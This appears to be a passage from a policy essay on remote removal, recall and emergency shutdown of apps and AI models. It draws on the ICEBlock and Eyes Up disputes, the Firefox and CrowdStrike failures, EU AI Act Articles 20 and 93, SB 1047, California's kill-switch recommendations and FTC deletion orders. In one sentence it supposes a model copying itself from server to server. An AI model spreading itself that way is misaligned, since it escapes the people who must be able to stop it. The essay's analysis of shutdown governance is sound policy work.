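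Whether officials forced Apple to remove the ICEBlock app is still in dispute. The government argues that Apple had its own reasons to moderate its store and that nothing officials said amounted to a threat, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Aaron v. Bondi*. *Apple says it removed the ICEBlock app over fears of agents’ safety* (Sellers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Apple attributed the decision to concerns about agents' safety, including some the administration had raised, after a fatal shooting at an ICE office in Dallas. That explanation is compatible with either side's account. By mid-November the judge had not ruled on the government's request to dismiss the case.

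A similar lawsuit has ended in a developer's favour. *The Federal Government Used Jawboning to Censor ICE Transparency Initiatives* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that Apple removed Eyes Up, an app for posting videos and information about ICE activity, at about the same time. "Jawboning" means using informal pressure where an official has no power to give an order. A judge found that the government's demands had probably violated the developer's right to free speech, according to AppleInsider's *Trump administration backs down after pushing Apple to pull ICE tracking app* (2026). Focal News' *Trump administration backs off effort to censor Indiana man's ICE monitoring app* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the government agreed to stop pressing Apple and Meta to remove the app, and the judge's order against the government became permanent. The settlement came 13 months after the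 removal, and an app about current events can lose most of its value in that time.

No statute gave these officials the power to withdraw apps, but they could ask a company that had that power and might want to avoid a dispute with them. Foreign governments also request removals. Apple removed more than 1,700 apps at their request in 2024, according to company figures cited by EFF.

### Mistakes that reach every machine

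Mozilla's Firefox browser runs only add-ons that carry a valid digital signature. On the night of 3 May 2019, a Mozilla certificate needed to verify those signatures expired because nobody had renewed it. Firefox rechecks its add-ons about once a day, so over the following hours it disabled nearly all of them, on one computer after another. Nobody had decided to withdraw the add-ons, and they were as safe as they had been the day before.

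Tor Browser, which people use to hide their identity online, is built on Firefox, so it lost NoScript, an add-on that blocks potentially dangerous code on websites. Some Tor Browser users depend on that protection for their physical safety.

Mozilla issued a new certificate and began sending it out within about half a day. The quickest route was a system it normally used for experiments, but some people had switched that system off for privacy reasons and had to switch it back on or wait for a new version of Firefox. Mozilla later deleted the usage data it had collected from all users during the week of the repair, since some had agreed to share it only to get their add-ons back. It also asked people not to uninstall the disabled add-ons, because that would erase their settings. Those who left them alone generally got everything back, which would not have happened if Firefox had deleted the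 add-ons.

CrowdStrike's failure on 19 July 2024 was much worse. The company's security program, Falcon, runs deep inside Windows, with the kind of access that remote removal requires. CrowdStrike regularly sends it small files that describe new threats, much as Apple sends rules to XProtect. That morning's file made Falcon look for a 21st piece of data when it had only 20. Windows crashed, and on many computers it crashed again at every restart.

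CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers had crashed by then, and airlines, hospitals and banks had to cancel or postpone work. Many of the computers couldn't stay on long enough to receive the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand, one at a time. An automatic check had approved the file because of a bug in the check. Customers who had chosen to delay new versions of Falcon weren't protected, because the delay didn't apply to threat files. Afterwards, CrowdStrike began sending such files out in stages and gave customers more control over when they arrive.

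A list of banned AI models would reach devices the same way CrowdStrike's file did, and a wrong entry could stop a model in thousands of hospitals before anyone noticed. Smaller errors like this already happen with apps. Bayton's *Can Google Play Protect remove apps from managed devices without admin approval?* warns that Google's scanner can disable or delete an app a company has installed on its employees' phones without asking the company's administrator. If Google has misjudged the app, the company can appeal, but it may already have lost a program it depends on.

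### Recall and withdrawal in the EU AI Act

EU law gives "withdrawal" a narrower meaning than it usually has for apps and models. Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines it as any measure that aims to prevent an AI system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. This resembles delisting because it concerns copies that haven't reached users. A recall is any measure that, after organisations have received a system, aims to return it to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use. Remote removal and remote disabling would both be forms of recall.

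Article 20 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. The provider must also tell its distributors and, where applicable, the organisations using the system. If a national authority finds that a system breaks the rules, it can order corrective action, a withdrawal or a recall, with a deadline of at most 15 working days. Most high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, in some cases until August 2028.

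The Commission itself supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and has been able to enforce the rules for them since 2 August 2026. Article 93 lets it request that a provider comply with its obligations, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

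The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider and make any resulting commitments binding. It must hear the provider before imposing a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can review the amount. Vinogradov and Aaron had no comparable rights against Apple's decisions.

#### Recalling weights that people already have

The Act's definition of recall was written for an AI *system*, meaning a working product, but Article 93 applies the word to a *model*. The definition doesn't explain how a provider should recall a file of weights that strangers have copied. But it does cover any measure "aiming" at the result. A provider could delete its own file, ask repositories and cloud companies to remove theirs, publish a corrected version and warn everyone it could reach. It could then plausibly argue that it had carried out a recall, even if thousands of copies were still running.

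An authority can also act against a business that uses the copy, because the Act's rules on high-risk systems cover "deployers", the organisations that use a system in their work. If a hospital had built a high-risk system on downloaded weights, a national authority could order it to stop using the system. The authority would not need a delete command, because the hospital has a known address and strong reasons to obey the law.

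The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a hobbyist running a recalled model at home would have no duty as a deployer to stop. For downloaded weights, a recall under the Act is more like a car recall than Google's deletion of malware. The manufacturer announces the defect, and much depends on whether owners respond. Phone owners kept harmful apps for an average of about three weeks after Norton's alerts, and people who had chosen a model themselves would probably respond more slowly.

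### Shutdown duties in the United States

SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to build the ability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown" before they trained one of the largest models. A full shutdown meant stopping the training and operation of the model and its derivatives, but only where the developer controlled them. No developer could have stopped every copy of a model after publishing its weights, so a duty to do so would have amounted to a ban on publishing them.

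A second shutdown duty in the bill, which has attracted less attention, would have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to be able to shut down the machines a customer was using to train or run a model. This would have covered some copies outside the developer's control, though not those on people's own hardware. Developers would also have had to consider the risk that a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

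Newsom returned to the idea in September 2026 after a series of incidents in which AI agents attacked outside systems. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) describes his executive order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. The order asked for recommendations but didn't itself require a shutoff, according to *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (CBS News, 2026). *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) named four advisers and listed a mandatory emergency shutoff for the most advanced models among the proposals they would consider.

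The recommendations, published on 18 November, go further than SB 1047, the vetoed bill that would have made developers install a shutdown switch. Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state could also order an immediate shutdown itself in an emergency. The plan is not yet law, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Legislators will have to define an emergency and decide whether the order can apply to anyone besides the developer.

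New York is at an earlier stage. Governor Kathy Hochul has said the state could also require an AI "kill switch" (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

### Orders to delete a model

US regulators have already made companies destroy models, though usually because of how the companies obtained their data, not because the models were dangerous. Margot Kaminski, a law professor, traces the practice in a review for the legal journal Jotwell. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, ordered the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to delete data it had wrongly collected from people, along with any algorithms derived from that data. Similar orders followed against Everalbum, Weight Watchers, Ring, Edmodo, Rite Aid and Avast between 2021 and 2024. US copyright law also lets courts order the destruction of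 articles that can be used to make unlawful copies.

Such an order works well when the company has the only copy, but it would do very little about an open-weight model. The FTC's order against Rite Aid, over the pharmacy chain's unfair use of facial recognition, went somewhat further. It required the company to instruct third parties that had received its data to delete models they had trained on it. This is practical when a company knows its recipients, but the provider of a model with 50,000 anonymous downloads would not know whom to instruct.

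Kaminski discusses two legal scholars who think regulators should use deletion more carefully. One of them, Daniel Wilf-Townsend, calls the present approach a "no bad bytes" rule, because a small amount of unlawful data can lead to the deletion of an entire model. For a large language model, that data might account for almost none of the model's value. He would have regulators consider how much of the value came from the unlawful data, how culpable the company was, who would suffer from the deletion, and whether a milder remedy such as filtering would work. Kaminski replies that it may be very hard to put a value on one part of the data, and that avoiding such calculations was part of deletion's appeal.

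Christina Lee separates deletion as a penalty for misusing data from deletion as a product recall. A recall requires only a pattern of dangerous defects in normal or foreseeable use, not wrongdoing. In other industries, recalls escalate from warning labels and small repairs to refunds and a halt in production. Lee also points out that other companies often build products on a large model, so deleting it may punish people who did nothing wrong, while the company that misused it is elsewhere in the supply chain. Lee accepts deletion when the possible harm is great enough.

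| Rule or proposal | Who can act | What it covers | Personal copy on a laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and national authorities | Products on the market and in professional use | The owner is not a deployer |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The Commission, through the provider | Models on the EU market | No method specified |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developers and computing companies | Models the developer controls, and rented clusters | Not covered |
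| FTC deletion orders | The FTC, through the company | The company's own models, and sometimes those of third parties | Normally out of reach |
| California's recommendations (not law) | The state | Dangerous models in an emergency | For the coming bill to settle |

### The case for a fast power, and against it

A regulator that must win a lawsuit before acting would be too slow for some dangers. If a model is helping people break into hospitals' computers, people are harmed every day the case continues. Four or five generations of AI models now appear in about the time the Eyes Up case took to settle. Companies can't always be trusted to act on their own either, because shutting down a popular model loses them money and customers. Officials may also have intelligence about an attack that the company lacks.

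The objection is that whatever makes a withdrawal effective against malware makes it equally effective against anything else. ICEBlock became almost unavailable to new users because American iPhones have only one official source of apps. If it had been a program for ordinary computers, Aaron could have offered it on his own website. A government that could stop any AI model within hours could stop one that answered questions about the government's misconduct, and would probably cite public safety as the reason. ICEBlock's opponents also cited safety, and some may have been sincere.

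Just Security identifies another problem with how Washington suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Ten days earlier, the administration had published an executive order that made federal oversight of advanced models voluntary. Without a binding procedure, foreign governments and customers could only guess which model might be next and whether officials would favour companies they liked. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, called the suspension a significant escalation in the politicisation of AI, but also blamed Anthropic for inviting strict controls. The uncertainty also reduces safety, because it pushes careful customers towards downloaded weights.

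These dangers would exist even without a legal power to order withdrawals. Companies can already withdraw the models they host, and governments have already pressured companies. Without a statute, that pressure comes through phone calls and letters, which leave less for a court to examine. This is a good argument for a narrow statutory power, provided that the law also forbids informal pressure.

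### Safeguards that leave the power usable

Published criteria help only if the person applying them has to show that the case meets them. Apple had written rules for its store, but its notice to Aaron replaced "likely" with "can", and nobody independent checked. The rules for withdrawing an AI model could require an order to name the dangerous ability, describe the evidence that the model has it, and explain what it adds to tools people can already get. The dispute over Fable 5 centred on these points. Some of the evidence will be too sensitive to publish, since a description of a jailbreak teaches people how to use it, but a judge or a security-cleared expert could still see that evidence.

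An emergency shutdown order could take effect before review but expire after 14 days, like the FBI's malware warrants, unless a court or an independent panel renewed it. The government would have to defend its reasons within those two weeks. A government with a strong case would lose almost nothing, and a company wouldn't have to wait a year for a hearing.

Disabling a model before deleting it allows officials to act on weaker evidence, because they can undo a mistake. Suppose that there is a probability p that a model is dangerous. Let H be the harm that acting now would prevent if the danger is real, and C the cost of acting if it is not. Acting does more good than harm on average when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, which is the same as

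p > C ÷ (C + H)

If H is nine times C, a 10% chance of danger is enough to justify disabling the model. Suppose that deletion would make a false alarm ten times as damaging, because customers would permanently lose versions they had fine-tuned. The threshold rises to about 53%. Nobody will have exact numbers in a real emergency, but the comparison shows why a regulator might reasonably disable a model first and wait for better evidence before ordering anyone to destroy it. A stolen model is an exception, because its rightful provider keeps a copy and deleting the thief's wouldn't harm honest users.

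Sending a command out in stages limits the damage from technical errors. If CrowdStrike had tried its file on 1% of the affected machines and waited for reports, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Staging delays the command for the remaining devices by perhaps an hour or two. That is tolerable for a model that gives bad medical advice, but much less so for one that is copying itself from server to server, so the law or the provider's plan would need to allow exceptions for fast-moving dangers.

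Engineers also have to decide what happens when the control system breaks. When a certificate expired, Firefox disabled software that Mozilla had never objected to. Chrome avoids this problem by keeping its small built-in models when Google's server doesn't respond. A licence system for larger models could also let them keep running for a limited time during an outage. This would give an owner determined to evade a withdrawal more time to use the model, but that is probably worth accepting to keep a hospital's model running.

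The people affected by a withdrawal need notice and something to fall back on. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider critical infrastructure before they built a shutdown. A regulator could go further and let named hospitals or power companies keep a restricted version of a model while they changed to another, as the Commerce Department did when it let approved organisations return to Mythos 5 first. A notice should give the reason, the name of whoever ordered the withdrawal, and a way to appeal to someone who didn't make the original decision, all of which Vinogradov went without for weeks.

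Compensation is harder to design. Amazon could refund $3.20 because every customer had paid a known price, but a free model has no price to refund, and a company that pays to use a model may lose far more from a sudden shutdown than it paid in fees. If a government had to pay for losses when a court found its order unjustified, it would have a reason to check its evidence first. It might also hesitate in a real emergency, so a legislature could reasonably limit payment to orders that officials issued without following the published procedure.
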